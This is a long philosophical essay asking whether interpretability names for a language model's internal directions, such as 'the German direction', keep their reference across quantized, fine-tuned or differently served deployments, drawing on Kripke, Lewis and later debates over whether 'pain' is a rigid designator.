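# Do Descriptions of an AI System's Internal States Pick Out the Same Thing in Every Deployment?

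## Names, descriptions and the ways AI deployments differ

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks and name the things they find, such as "the refusal direction" or "the desperate vector". They use these names much as a chemist uses "water". A name usually comes from work on one model running in one way, but people keep using it when the model later runs on other hardware, with lower numerical precision, or for thousands of users at once. Whether the name still picks out the same thing is partly an engineering question and partly a question about how names work, on which philosophers of language have had a detailed theory since about 1970.

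Suppose a laboratory finds a list of numbers that, when added to a language model's internal state, makes the model reply in German to questions in other languages. The laboratory calls this list "the German direction". A company then takes the model, rounds its numbers to make it cheaper to run, and serves the rounded copy to customers on a different make of chip. Does "the German direction" refer to anything in the company's copy? If so, does it refer to the original list, the list that the laboratory's procedure would find in the copy, or whatever in the copy produces German?

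### How a language model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes a new list for each token, called its activation at that layer, from the previous layer's activations for that token and the tokens before it. The last layer's activation yields a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights, usually billions of numbers set during training, determine how each layer's activations are computed from the previous layer's. The weights stay the same between conversations, while activations are computed anew for each input.

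An activation of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction (or vector) is a line in that space along which researchers take a concept or behaviour to vary. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common way to find one, called a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over one set of inputs from the average over a contrasting set. The researchers did this at four layers in each model, favouring the middle and later ones, and used an instruction dataset called Dolly to obtain an "answer in German" direction. Steering means adding some multiple of such a direction to the activations during a run.

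The direction and the German language are different things. The direction is what *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a representational vehicle, an internal signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode some content. Early work on image models suggested that single neurons might be the vehicles for attributes such as red or vertical edge. Many researchers now hypothesise that networks spread each attribute over many neurons, which is one reason researchers tend to name directions rather than single neurons.

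A deployment is one way of running a model: particular weights, precision, hardware, serving software and context. Two deployments of what a company sells as one model can differ in at least these respects:

- The chip. Different processors may carry out long sums in a different order, and because computers round as they go, the order can matter. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.
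- The batch size, meaning the number of requests that a server processes together. It rises and falls with the load on the server, and it too can change the order of the sums.
- The precision. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, so the weights themselves shift slightly.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training. It changes the weights in order to change behaviour, by a little or a lot.
- The context, meaning the text that the model is processing, including the company's instructions and the earlier conversation. It leaves the weights alone and can change the activations completely.

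These are very unequal changes. Someone who claims that a name survives "a change of deployment" therefore needs to specify which change.

### Rigid and non-rigid terms

The theory of naming that bears on the German direction comes from three lectures Saul Kripke gave at Princeton in January 1970. In *Naming and Necessity*, he calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else could have been Nixon, but "the President of the United States in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the election. Scott Soames turns this into a test in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*. A term "n" is rigid if the thing that is actually n could not have existed without being n, and nothing else could have been n.

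What a term refers to in another situation depends on how actual speakers use it when they talk about that situation, not on what people in that situation would call things. *Kripke on Modality* accordingly separates speaking of a situation from speaking in it. Nixon would still have been Nixon if his parents had called him something else. Similarly, if the company's engineers extract their own vector and label it "the German direction", they have in effect introduced a second name with the same spelling. Whether each name is rigid is a separate question.

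A term can be rigid in two ways. "Saul Kripke" is rigid by stipulation, because speakers use it for that man whatever situation they are discussing. "The successor of 2", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, is rigid because of what it describes, since only 3 could come right after 2. (Kripke's own example is "the smallest prime".) Most descriptions are not rigid. "The number of planets", for example, would pick out a different number if the solar system had more or fewer planets.

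Kripke discussed ordinary names and words for substances, species and natural phenomena, so a direction in a neural network is a new case. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts theories of reference to AI, but to settle what a system's own terms refer to, not what human names for its states refer to. Still, extending Kripke's account to these directions is fairly natural. "The difference of mean activations over these two sets of inputs" is a description, and it can pick out one vector in the laboratory's model and a slightly different one in the company's. It would become rigid, like "the successor of 2", only if it also specified the weights and every rounding step, so that the calculation had one possible answer, but it would then be too narrow for everyday use.

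A description can also fix a term's reference without giving its meaning. Kripke imagines someone who introduces "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. The description settles which length the speaker has in mind. If someone had heated the stick then, it would have been longer than one metre, but the length of a metre would not have changed. The speaker knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long, even though it might not have been. Similarly, a laboratory that uses a difference of means to fix the reference of "the German direction" knows without further experiment that the German direction is the vector it computed, but it has to test whether adding that vector produces German.

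Engineers already use a similar distinction. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) studies steering maps, which are rules for shifting activations, on models before and after quantization. The paper calls a map "transferred" if it was fitted at full precision and applied to the quantized model, and "refitted" if it was fitted again on the quantized model's own activations. In Kripke's terms (the application is not the paper's), transferring keeps the thing originally picked out, while refitting keeps the description and finds what satisfies it in the quantized model. The two can give slightly different results, since *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports that directions extracted again after quantization are nearly, but not exactly, parallel to the originals.

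### Identity, necessity and discovery

Rigidity has a consequence for statements of identity, such as "the German direction is the direction that switches the model's output language". If x = y, then necessarily x = y. This follows from two premises. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, and if x and y are one thing, then whatever holds of x holds of y. Since x is necessarily identical with x, y is necessarily identical with x as well.

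MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kripke's objection to the identity theory* (2011) emphasises that the necessity of identity is not a claim about language. Language enters when people state the identity with names. If M and N are rigid terms that actually pick out the same thing, they both pick out that thing in every situation where it exists, so "M is N" is true in all of those situations. If either term is non-rigid, they can pick out different things in some situations. "Sting is Gordon Sumner" is therefore necessary, while "Sting is the husband of Trudie Styler" is true but might not have been.

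Such an identity can be necessary even if nobody can know it just by thinking about it. The ancients called a body they saw in the evening "Hesperus" and one they saw in the morning "Phosphorus", and it took astronomy to establish that both were Venus. Truths of this sort are called necessary a posteriori because they hold in every possible situation but can be known only by investigation. Before Kripke, philosophers generally thought that there were none. Some still object that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses the same thought as "Hesperus is Hesperus", which can be known without observation, but they do not deny that people had to discover that the two names referred to one planet.

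Water is the standard example for substances. People first identified it by its look, feel and taste, and chemists established only much later that it is H2O. In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines a liquid that resembles water in all the familiar ways but has a different atomic structure. He holds that such a liquid would be "fool's water", like fool's gold, whether it actually existed or was only part of an imagined situation. If he is right, water could not have been anything but H2O, and people who feel that it could are imagining a situation in which something else looked and tasted the same.

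The case of water and H2O needs more than logic, however, because "H2O", unlike "Phosphorus", is a formula with a descriptive meaning. *Kripke on Modality* adds the premise that if a substance has a definite composition, nothing with a different composition would count as that substance. A set of lecture notes, *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), reaches the same conclusion differently. Speakers introduce "water" as a name for the chemical kind of some sample. A thing belongs to at most one chemical kind, and the sample turns out to be H2O, so the kind water is the kind H2O. Both arguments already assume a view of what makes two samples the same substance, which for chemicals is having the same composition. There is no agreed standard for when two directions in a network are the same. Candidates include having the same numbers, having the same effect on the output and occupying the same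 place in the wider computation.

An objection to the necessity of identity shows why this gap is a problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a clay statue made by joining two pieces of clay, so that the statue and the whole lump come into existence together. Someone then blows the statue up, and both cease to exist at the same moment. Gibbard concluded that the statue and the lump were identical but might not have been, because if someone had squeezed the clay into a ball, the lump would have survived and the statue would not. He also concluded that a name is rigid only relative to a sort of thing, such as statue or lump. The more orthodox reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the statue and the lump were always two things, and the lump constituted the statue. The laboratory's vector and the state that produces German could be related in the same way.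 They may coincide in the laboratory's copy but not in the company's, and on either account someone has to decide which of them the name refers to.

### Terms for kinds, roles and occupants

Once people expect to find "the German direction" in many copies of a model, the phrase works more like "water" or "tiger", even though it looks like a name for one thing. "Water" and "tiger" are kind terms, which are general words for a sort of thing, state or process. Kripke thought that many kind terms are rigid, as names are, but philosophers disagree about what rigidity means for them.

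On the simplest account, which Soames sets out, a general term is rigid if it designates the same property or kind in every possible situation in which that kind exists. "Blue" is rigid by this test, but "the colour of a cloudless sky at noon" is not, because the sky might have been another colour. However, nearly every single-word general term is then rigid too, including "bachelor" and "automobile". Inan (2007), in *Rigid general terms and essential predicates*, lays out the dilemma from which much of the debate starts. Almost no ordinary term is rigid if a general term designates the set of things it applies to, since there might have been more or fewer tigers, but almost every term is rigid if it designates a kind.

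Some philosophers call a general term rigid only when it applies to things essentially. On this view, "tiger" is rigid because no tiger could have existed without being a tiger, but "bachelor" is not, because any bachelor might have married. Inan replies that this excludes far too much. A rectangular desk top would still exist if someone sawed off its corners, so "rectangle" would not be rigid, and neither would "blue" or "metre", which Kripke himself treated as rigid. Inan also thinks the proposal misapplies Kripke's test. Blue things might not have been blue, but the colour blue could not have been another colour, and only the fact about the colour bears on whether the word is rigid. The 2011 lecture notes add that the proposal would not explain why cats are necessarily animals, because it allows for a possible creature that is essentially a cat and essentially not an animal.

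The view that a rigid general term designates the same species, substance or property in every situation still has defenders. *General Terms and Non-Trivial Rigid Designation* lists Bernard Linsky, Nathan Salmon and Joseph LaPorte among them, and Stephen Schwartz and Soames among the critics. Haraldsen (2018) distinguishes two demands on any such account. It must not make every general term rigid, and any non-rigid reading it allows must make some difference. He doubts that anyone will find a definition that meets both.

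The claim that a name for an AI state, such as "the German direction", rigidly designates a kind is not very informative until someone specifies the kind. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with whole systems. The criteria for when two systems are the same depend on the kind one chooses, and a broad functional kind such as "predictor" groups a medical risk score with military targeting software. "State that affects the language of the output" would be just as broad, since almost any multilingual model has such a state.

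A recurring question in this subject is whether a word names a role or its occupant. A role is a pattern of typical causes and effects, and its occupant is the state that actually fills it in a given system. Kripke's discussion of light illustrates the difference, though he does not use these terms. People identify light as whatever affects their eyes in such a way that they see, and a stream of photons fills that role. If sound waves had given some creature the same visual impressions, sound would have filled the role for that creature. Kripke denies that it would have been light, because "light" names the phenomenon that actually fills the role. Other words name the role itself. A thermostat, for example, is anything that regulates temperature in the right way, whether it uses a metal strip or a microprocessor. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether "pain" works like "light"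 or like "thermostat".

"The German direction" could name either a role or the thing that occupies it. The role is roughly that of a state that the model's processing produces when German is called for and that makes German tokens more likely. If the phrase names the role, it applies in the company's copy as long as something there plays that role. If it names the occupant, it applies only if the same line in activation space, or one close enough to count, plays that role in the copy. Kripke's theory does not specify how close the line must be, so that has to be decided separately.

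### Three questions about the same name

Someone who asks whether a name "still applies" in another deployment could mean any of three things: whether the term still refers to the same thing when we discuss a deployment that might have existed, whether the named state occurs in another actual deployment, or whether evidence from one deployment justifies using the term for another.

Speakers can largely decide what they refer to when they talk about deployments that never happened. An engineer may wonder what the German direction would have done had the model been run at lower precision, and she can stipulate that she means that same direction. Kripke makes this point against people who picture a possible world as a distant country, where a traveller sees people's qualities and has to work out which of them is Nixon. He replies that possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful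 telescopes". His critics answer that such a stipulation works only if something already determines what the name refers to. If parents point at a baby and pronounce a name, something must make it the name of the child and not of the child's body. When a researcher points at a vector, there are at least as many things she could be naming.

Whether the state occurs on the company's server is a separate question, and someone has to examine the server to answer it. Having a rigid name for the state doesn't settle this. "Nixon" is rigid even though Nixon might never have been born, and "water" designates the same kind even when people are talking about a planet that has none. As Soames explains, the kind that "water" designates stays fixed from one possible situation to the next, while the quantities of stuff that are water vary.

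A direction is a list of numbers, so an engineer can add the laboratory's vector to the activations of any network with the right number of dimensions. In a network unrelated to the original, the vector may do nothing intelligible, because that network may not use the direction for the same purpose. Even in the laboratory's own model, "present" can mean either that the weights give the direction its effect on language or that the current activation lies far along it. While the model summarises a contract in French, the first may be true and the second false.

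It can also be hard to tell whether two deployments share the same internal state. People place new items in a kind by characteristics they noticed in the first sample, and Kripke describes how this can go wrong. Some characteristics may be peculiar to the sample, as yellowness would be if gold from elsewhere proved to be white. An item may also have all the familiar characteristics but belong to another kind, as with elements in the same column of the periodic table that closely resemble each other. A German reply from the company's copy is inconclusive for this second reason, because it may come from the named direction or from an instruction to write in German that works by some other route inside the network. The laboratory's results are also better evidence about a copy that differs only in batch size than about one that has gone through months of further training.

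Suppose the further training was so extensive that the copy now controls its output language by different means. An engineer can still talk about the German direction and mean the laboratory's vector, but the state the laboratory named no longer occurs in the copy. Someone who relied on the laboratory's tests would see the copy answer in German and wrongly conclude that the state was occurring.

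## Thought experiments about pain

Philosophers have used a single example, the word "pain", in much of their dispute over roles and occupants. The dispute grew out of a theory about the brain that was already well known when Kripke gave his lectures on naming.

### Sensations as brain processes

In 1956 the British philosopher and psychologist Place argued in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* that "consciousness is a brain process" is a reasonable scientific hypothesis, though not necessarily true. Most philosophers at the time thought that logic alone ruled it out, because people can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brains, and "she has a pain but nothing is going on in her brain" is not a contradiction. Place replied that this reasoning confuses two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is a definition, so it is true whatever the world is like.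 "His table is an old packing case" describes what the table is made of, and someone has to look at the table to find out. The meanings of "table" and "packing case" are unconnected, yet this table is a packing case and nothing else. Place thought that "consciousness is a brain process" resembled the statement about the table.

Place also asked when two sets of observations are observations of the same event. Correlation is not enough. The tides follow the phases of the moon, but nobody concludes that a record of the tides is a record of the moon. Lightning, however, is identified with a motion of electric charges because that motion directly explains the flash people see. To show that a sensation is a brain process, scientists would therefore have to use what happens in people's brains to explain what they report about their sensations. Place admitted that closer attention to a sensation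 would never reveal nerve impulses, whereas someone who walks into a cloud can see that it consists of droplets.

Three years later the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended the same view and insisted that he meant strict identity, the sense in which 7 is identical to the smallest prime number greater than 5. His main reason was simplicity. Physics seemed to be on its way to explaining everything else about living things, and if sensations were something beyond brain processes, peculiar basic laws would have to link them to arrangements of billions of neurons. He also argued that people can talk about their sensations without knowing anything about their brains, just as a peasant who knows nothing about electricity can talk about lightning, which is an electric discharge.

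Smart called such identities contingent, meaning that they might have been false. One of his reasons was that scientists might some day give up the electrical account of lightning. However, this shows only that the account rests on evidence. Smart did not separate this point from the question of whether lightning could have been something other than an electric discharge.

The objection that worried Smart most came from the philosopher Max Black, who argued that even if a sensation is a brain process, people must recognise it by some property, and that property may not be physical. Smart answered that a person who reports an orange after-image is saying something like what is going on in them is like what goes on when they are awake, with their eyes open, and there is an orange in front of them in good light. Such a report leaves open what is going on, which could turn out to be a brain process.

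### Kripke's argument

Near the end of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke turned his theory of names against Place, Smart and their followers. His example is the claim that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres. These are a type of nerve fibre, but philosophers use the phrase as a stand-in for whatever brain state goes with pain, and Kripke remarked that he knew virtually nothing about them. The argument runs as follows:

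1. "Pain" is a rigid designator. It names a certain phenomenon, and pain could not have been any other phenomenon.
2. "C-fibre stimulation" is a rigid designator too.
3. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, it is so necessarily, and neither could occur without the other.
4. It seems that each could occur without the other.
5. Nobody can show that this appearance is an illusion in the way that works for heat and molecular motion.
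6. The appearance is therefore probably right, and pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

The identity theorists could cite a familiar example of a contingent identity. Benjamin Franklin was both the first Postmaster General of the United States and the inventor of bifocals, though he might never have invented anything. Kripke replied that this identity is contingent only because "the inventor of bifocals" is not rigid. For pain to fit this example, being a pain would have to be a contingent property of a brain state, as being an inventor was of Franklin. The pain you had yesterday could then have existed without being a pain, or even a sensation, which Kripke thought "self-evidently absurd".

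A more promising defence accepts that the identity is necessary and explains why it looks contingent. Kripke himself had given such an explanation for heat. Heat is necessarily molecular motion, yet many people feel that it might have turned out to be something else. Kripke argues that people pick out heat by a sensation it produces in them, which he calls S, and that heat need not have produced S. There could have been creatures who felt S in the presence of something else, or who felt nothing when molecules moved quickly. Anyone who seems to imagine heat without molecular motion is imagining such creatures, and if something else makes them feel S, it is not heat, just as "fool's water" is not water.

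The same explanation fails when Kripke applies it to pain. If someone seems to imagine C-fibre stimulation without pain, the explanation would be that she is really imagining C-fibre stimulation that nobody feels as pain. But if nobody feels it as pain, there is no pain, so she is still imagining what the identity theorist says is impossible. The explanation also fails for pain without C-fibre stimulation. A person can have the sensation of heat when no heat is present, but anyone who feels as if she is in pain is in pain. In Kripke's terms, people pick out heat by an accidental property, the sensation it causes in them, whereas they pick out pain by how it feels, which is essential to it.

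Kripke gives the same argument as a story about creation. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. He has to do more to make creatures feel the heat, but the heat can exist without them. After he creates C-fibres and stimulates them, however, he still seems to have to decide whether creatures feel the stimulation as pain, a tickle, warmth or nothing at all. If he has that choice, pain is something more than the stimulation.

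Kripke said that his considerations told heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he did not regard them as a proof, since there might be an explanation other than the usual ones that fail. The argument also does not need a general theory of rigid kind terms, which philosophers still lack. Speaks (2018) points out in *Kripke's argument against materialism* that "pain" can function here as the name of a single property, so the usual test of rigidity applies to it.

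### Lewis's reply

The American philosopher David Lewis agreed that everything is necessarily identical with itself, but he denied that "pain" is rigid. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he starts from what he calls folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory by which people predict and explain each other's behaviour. In this theory, each mental state has a typical causal role. Pain, very roughly, is the state that injury causes and that makes people wince, groan and find it hard to concentrate. Lewis takes "pain" to mean "the state that typically occupies the pain role".

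Defining a mental state by its role risks circularity because the role of one mental state involves others. Pain, for example, leads to a desire that it stop, and that desire has its own role. Lewis avoids the circle by defining the words together. Suppose folk psychology had only three words for mental states, L, M and N. It would describe a single role for three states together, including their effects on each other, and M would be the second state in any trio that fills that role.

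Given this definition, Lewis can argue in two steps that pain is a brain state. The word "pain" means the state that occupies the pain role, and scientists have found that some brain state, perhaps C-fibre firing, occupies it. Pain is therefore that brain state. This conclusion might have been false, because a different state might have occupied the role. "Pain" would then have picked out that other state, just as "the number of planets" would have picked out a different number if there had been more planets. This doesn't imply that any state is only contingently identical with itself.

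For Lewis, a state can have the name that goes with a role without fitting the role perfectly, as long as it fits well enough. He admits that there is no sharp line between fitting badly and not fitting at all. If two states fit the role equally well, he is inclined to say that the name is ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

Lewis said he did not share Kripke's intuition that "pain" is rigid, and he offered a thought experiment against it. It compares a time when you were in severe pain with an imagined situation. In the actual situation, you were in the state that occupied the pain role in you, which people call "pain". The imagined situation is as similar as possible, except that a different state occupies the role and you are in that one instead. Lewis thinks you could not tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly names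 the state you were actually in, then you were not in pain in the imagined situation, and anyone can tell severe pain from no pain. Lewis concludes that "pain" is not rigid.

The thought experiment depends heavily on the claim that you could not tell if a different state took over the role of pain. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, gives a reason for this claim. Part of pain's causal role is to make people judge that they are in pain and to let them recognise it when it recurs, so any state that took over the whole role would produce the same judgements.

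Lewis anticipated the objection that the sufferer could tell the difference if the actual occupant of the role were some special non-physical state. He could not see why whether the occupant was physical should affect whether anyone notices the change. He also dismissed appeals to the "phenomenal character" of pain, which he thought either assumed a disputed philosophical doctrine or only repeated that pain is an experience.

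### "Pain" and "being in pain"

If different states could occupy the pain role in different possible situations, different states could also occupy it in different creatures now. Lewis mentions animals, aliens such as his well-known Martian, and artificial intelligences, which he thought might exist soon. He therefore identifies pain with a particular state only within a kind of creature. Pain in humans may be C-fibre firing, while pain in some other kind of creature is a different state.

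According to Lewis, all creatures in pain share a property, which he calls being in pain. A creature has this property if it is in whichever state occupies the pain role for its kind in its world. "Being in pain", in this sense, is a rigid designator because it picks out the same property in every possible situation, while "pain" is nonrigid because it picks out the state that occupies the role, which varies. Someone who feels sure that people would have been in the same condition if their brains had worked differently may therefore be right about being in pain, even if Lewis is right that "pain" would have named a different state.

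Many philosophers would prefer "pain" itself to name the shared property. Lewis objects that pain causes things, whereas the shared property is too miscellaneous to cause anything. He compares treating it as a cause to saying that some meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when the frying alone cooked it. He nevertheless calls the disagreement superficial, because he thinks his opponents have noticed the right properties and only given them the wrong names.

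The argument with Kripke is partly about the word "pain". In the 2007 blog post *Non-rigid atomic expressions*, Schwarz objects that "pain" would be a very unusual word if, as Lewis says, it picked out different things in different possible situations. Phrases such as "the door" and "my bike" do this, but Schwarz could not think of a single word in English or German that clearly does. Another philosopher suggested "tall". "If everybody were much taller than I am, I wouldn't be tall" sounds right, so the standard for being tall seems to shift with the situation. But it also seems possible for everybody to be tall, which suggests that speakers apply their actual standard to other situations. Schwarz takes "pain" to name the property of being in a state that occupies the pain role. This makes the word rigid, meaning that it names the same property in every possible situation, without making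 pain a brain state.

The failure to find examples is modest evidence, but it fits Soames's finding that nearly every single-word general term is rigid on the simplest account. Lewis would still ask how a word for the shared property could name something that makes people wince. Philosophers who agree with Schwarz have to say that the state that causes the wincing is not, strictly, what people call "pain", which Lewis thought was absurd.

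### Pelman's comparison

Kripke and Lewis both rely on what seems right to say about imagined cases. In *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'* (2015), Pelman compares their theories against a requirement he thinks any theory must meet: in every possible situation, "pain" should apply to all the states that someone feels as pain, and to no others.

Pelman separates Kripke's and Lewis's assumptions about the word "pain" from their assumptions about the state it refers to. Kripke holds that the word gets its referent in the actual world and keeps it when we discuss other possible situations. He also holds that nothing could be pain without feeling like pain, and that anything that felt like pain would be the same type of state. Lewis holds that the word refers to whatever state occupies the pain role in the situation under discussion. That state might not have felt like pain, and another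 state might have.

Despite these differences, the word "pain" can apply to the same states on Kripke's and Lewis's views. On Kripke's view, the word names a single type of state, which includes every state that feels like pain. Lewis's view gives the same result if occupying the pain role and feeling like pain are the same thing. Pelman has good grounds for attributing this claim to Lewis, who wrote that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are one and the same. Pelman then adds a third position, which combines Kripke's view of the word with Lewis's view of the state.

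| Position | What "pain" refers to in other situations | Is feeling like pain enough to be the same type of state? | Does "pain" apply to exactly the states felt as pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke | The type of state it actually names | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis | Whatever occupies the pain role there | No | Yes |
| Mixed position | The type of state it actually names | No | No, it misses some of them |

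Pelman shows that Lewis's thought experiment refutes only the mixed position. Lewis asks us to imagine a different state that feels exactly like actual pain, but Kripke would deny that such a state is possible. On Kripke's view, if a state feels exactly like pain, it is the same type of state, and "pain" applies to it. You would then be in pain in the imagined situation, as Lewis says, and "pain" could still be rigid.

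Pelman concludes from this that nobody can settle, even in principle, whether "pain" is rigid. His comparison shows only that judgements about which states count as pain in an imagined situation cannot decide between Kripke and Lewis, because the two theories agree about every such case. They still disagree about what could have happened to a particular state. Lewis has to accept the sentence "the pain you had this morning might have existed without hurting", since the brain state might have lacked its usual causes and effects. Pelman grants this and compares it to how a president might not have been president. Kripke has to reject the sentence, and most people would probably agree with him at first.

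Lewis can explain that reaction. The sentence is easy to confuse with "there might have been a pain that did not hurt", which he rejects as firmly as Kripke does, because a state without the role would not count as pain. So an intuition does bear on the question, but working out which sentence it is about takes some care. By then a philosopher's answer is likely to depend on the theory he or she already holds.

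Another case challenges the idea that occupying the pain role and feeling like pain are the same thing. Soames imagines beings who detect injuries through something like pleasant musical sounds. The sounds grow louder as the injury gets worse, their quality indicates its location, and they cause much the same changes of mind and behaviour as our pains do. If these beings do not feel pain, then a state can occupy the pain role without feeling like pain, and Lewis's theory fails Pelman's requirement. Lewis could reply that a pleasant sound would not have all the effects of pain, since people do not usually want pleasant things to stop. Soames doesn't know what to think about the case.

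Kripke's reply to Lewis's argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants to combine it with the identity theory. Suppose that C-fibre firing and some other kind of firing could both feel like pain. If everything that feels like pain is the same type of state, that type cannot be C-fibre firing. A physicalist who accepts that "pain" is rigid must therefore say either that no brain state other than C-fibre firing could feel like pain, or that pain is some broader physical state that both kinds of firing involve.

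### Pain as a necessary identity

Some physicalists hold that pain is a certain brain state in every possible situation, just as water is H2O, and that people who imagine either without the other are imagining something impossible. These physicalists then have to explain why it seems possible, which Kripke thought nobody could do.

Soames thinks Kripke was wrong about heat. In his view, people perceive heat directly, as he perceives his dog Lilly, rather than noticing a sensation and then introducing "heat" as a name for its unknown cause. If someone asks him what he uses "Lilly" to refer to, he looks at her and answers "to her", and if someone asks about "heat", he moves closer to the fire and answers "to that". So people have no description of heat to confuse with its name. Soames thinks it seems possible that heat is not molecular motion only because people need evidence to know that it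 is. They can coherently conceive of heat being something else, and they mistake what they can conceive for what could have been so.

The same explanation is available for pain, since we also need evidence to know whether pain is C-fibre firing. This removes the contrast on which Kripke's main argument depends. It leaves the identity to be settled by evidence, as physicalists want, but gives no reason to believe it.

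Soames finds a second argument in Kripke's text that does not depend on the contrast with heat. If surgeons had given you extra fibres that counteract the effects of C-fibre stimulation, the same stimulation that occurred during your headache this morning might have occurred while you felt pleasure. So if your headache could not have existed without being a pain, it was not that stimulation. The argument's weak point is its assumption that whatever is a pain is essentially a pain. Kripke treats this as part of "pain" being rigid, but Soames points out that the two are separate, since "blue" is rigid even though a blue thing could have been another colour. An identity theorist could also say that your headache was a larger brain state that could not have existed with the extra fibres in place. Soames judges Kripke's arguments inconclusive but allows that Kripke's conclusion may be true.

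Gozzano (2022), in *Blocking Kripke's Argument Against the Type-Identity Theory of Mind*, denies that anyone has really conceived of pain and C-fibre firing as separate. Gozzano argues that to imagine two people who feel the same pain but have different brain states, we need to know what would make their feelings the same. Similar behaviour is not enough, because people can react alike and feel differently. Similar brain states would make the feelings the same only if the identity theory were true. Similar bodies and injuries are not enough either, because nobody can say which bodily similarities matter.

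The remaining possibility is that two people feel the same pain if neither would notice a swap. Gozzano imagines that God swaps the pains of two women, Thelma and Louise. Louise can detect smaller differences in the intensity of pain than Thelma can, so she might notice the swap when Thelma does not. Their pains would then be the same by Thelma's standard but different by Louise's. Gozzano argues that there is nothing to pain beyond what the sufferer feels, so no further fact could show which of them is right. On this view, there is no fact about whether the two women feel the same pain, so the imagined case of the same feeling with different brain states cannot be set up.

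One could reply that Kripke does not need such fine comparisons. The swap makes it doubtful whether two neighbouring intensities are the same, but not whether someone is in agony or in no pain at all, and half of Kripke's argument requires only C-fibre stimulation without any pain. Gozzano answers that if we cannot say when two pains are the same, we cannot say when pain is absent either. He also draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of a person who feels cold at dawn and warm at noon, never notices a change along the way, and at some point does not know which she feels. But both points concern borderline cases. Lewis observes in another context that there is no exact point at which simmering becomes boiling, yet nobody doubts for that reason that some water is boiling and some is not.

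István Aranyosi, whose objection Gozzano quotes, avoids comparing two people by considering only himself. He finds it easy to conceive that he has no brain while everything feels just as it does now. Gozzano replies with Kripke's own view that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg or been a different sort of thing, so if I try to imagine that I am a robot in pain, I am imagining somebody else. This is a fair reply to the more extravagant examples, but an example with a smaller change avoids it. The same woman, born of the same parents, might have had slightly different nerve fibres and the same headache. If that is possible, her pain is not identical to C-fibre firing, and the argument about Thelma and Louise does not show that it is impossible. Gozzano's defence casts doubt on exact comparisons between people's feelings, but it does not refute Kripke's clearest cases.

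### What imagined cases can establish about a word

Thought experiments are good at exposing views that conflict with each other. Lewis's argument exposed a conflict in the mixed position, in which "pain" keeps its actual referent while a different type of state could feel exactly the same. A similar conflict can arise with names for states in a neural network, though none of these philosophers discusses them. Someone might say that "the German direction" rigidly names the line that a laboratory found in its own copy of a model, and also that any state that plays the same role in another copy is the German direction. If a different line could play that role, the two claims conflict. Imagining one such copy is enough to reveal the conflict, but it doesn't determine which claim to give up.

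Speakers have firmer intuitions about "pain" than about a technical term, because the word is old and everyone has felt pain. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conflicting strands in the common-sense idea of pain. People speak of a pain as something in a tooth or a knee, and also as an experience. Kripke and Lewis both draw on the idea of pain as an experience, so their cases test only part of how people use the word. A technical term has no such history, and the researchers who coin it can decide whether it names a role or the occupant of that role.

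A laboratory picks out the German direction by a procedure or by its effects, much as people pick out heat in Kripke's account. If the German direction turned out to be identical to a state that researchers had described in other terms, and the identity seemed contingent, one could explain this as Kripke does for heat, by saying that people were imagining a different state with the same effects. His argument about pain would give no reason to reject the identity, because no one picks out the German direction by how it feels.

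Deciding how a word works also settles less about the world than it can seem to in this debate. Speaks observes that if a term in Kripke's argument is non-rigid, we can replace it with a rigid one. Suppose Lewis is right about "pain", and we introduce "N" as a rigid name for the state that actually occupies the pain role in humans. If that state is C-fibre firing, N is necessarily C-fibre firing. The remaining disagreement is about whether N could have occurred without hurting, rather than about the meaning of "pain". Lewis says that it could, and Kripke says that a pain could not.

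Imagined cases are also a poor guide to whether different states fill the same role in two systems. Lewis describes two mechanical calculators of the same design. When they add columns of figures, each stores the amount to be carried in one of two registers, selected by a switch. Suppose the switch selects register A in one machine and register B in the other. Lewis says that the same state still fills the role in both, namely a state of whichever register the switch selects. He suggests that the same might be true of a kind of thinking that some people do on the left side of the brain and others on the right. Someone who knew only what the calculators did could not describe their shared state this way, because the description depends on how they are built.

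## Thought experiments about minds built differently

Lewis's two calculators have the same design, so someone who knows that design can describe a state they share. Philosophers have also imagined creatures that behave as people do but have nothing like a human brain. Such a creature might wince and groan when someone pricks it. Whether the word "pain" applies to it depends partly on whether the word names a role or the state that fills that role.

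### Pain as a computational state

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against identifying pain with any one brain state, because an octopus seems able to feel pain and its nervous system is very different from ours. The idea that one kind of mental state can occur in many physical makeups became known as multiple realization. Block (2002) illustrates it with addition in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*. If a brain can add 2, then adding 2 cannot be an electronic state, because a brain is not an electronic device.

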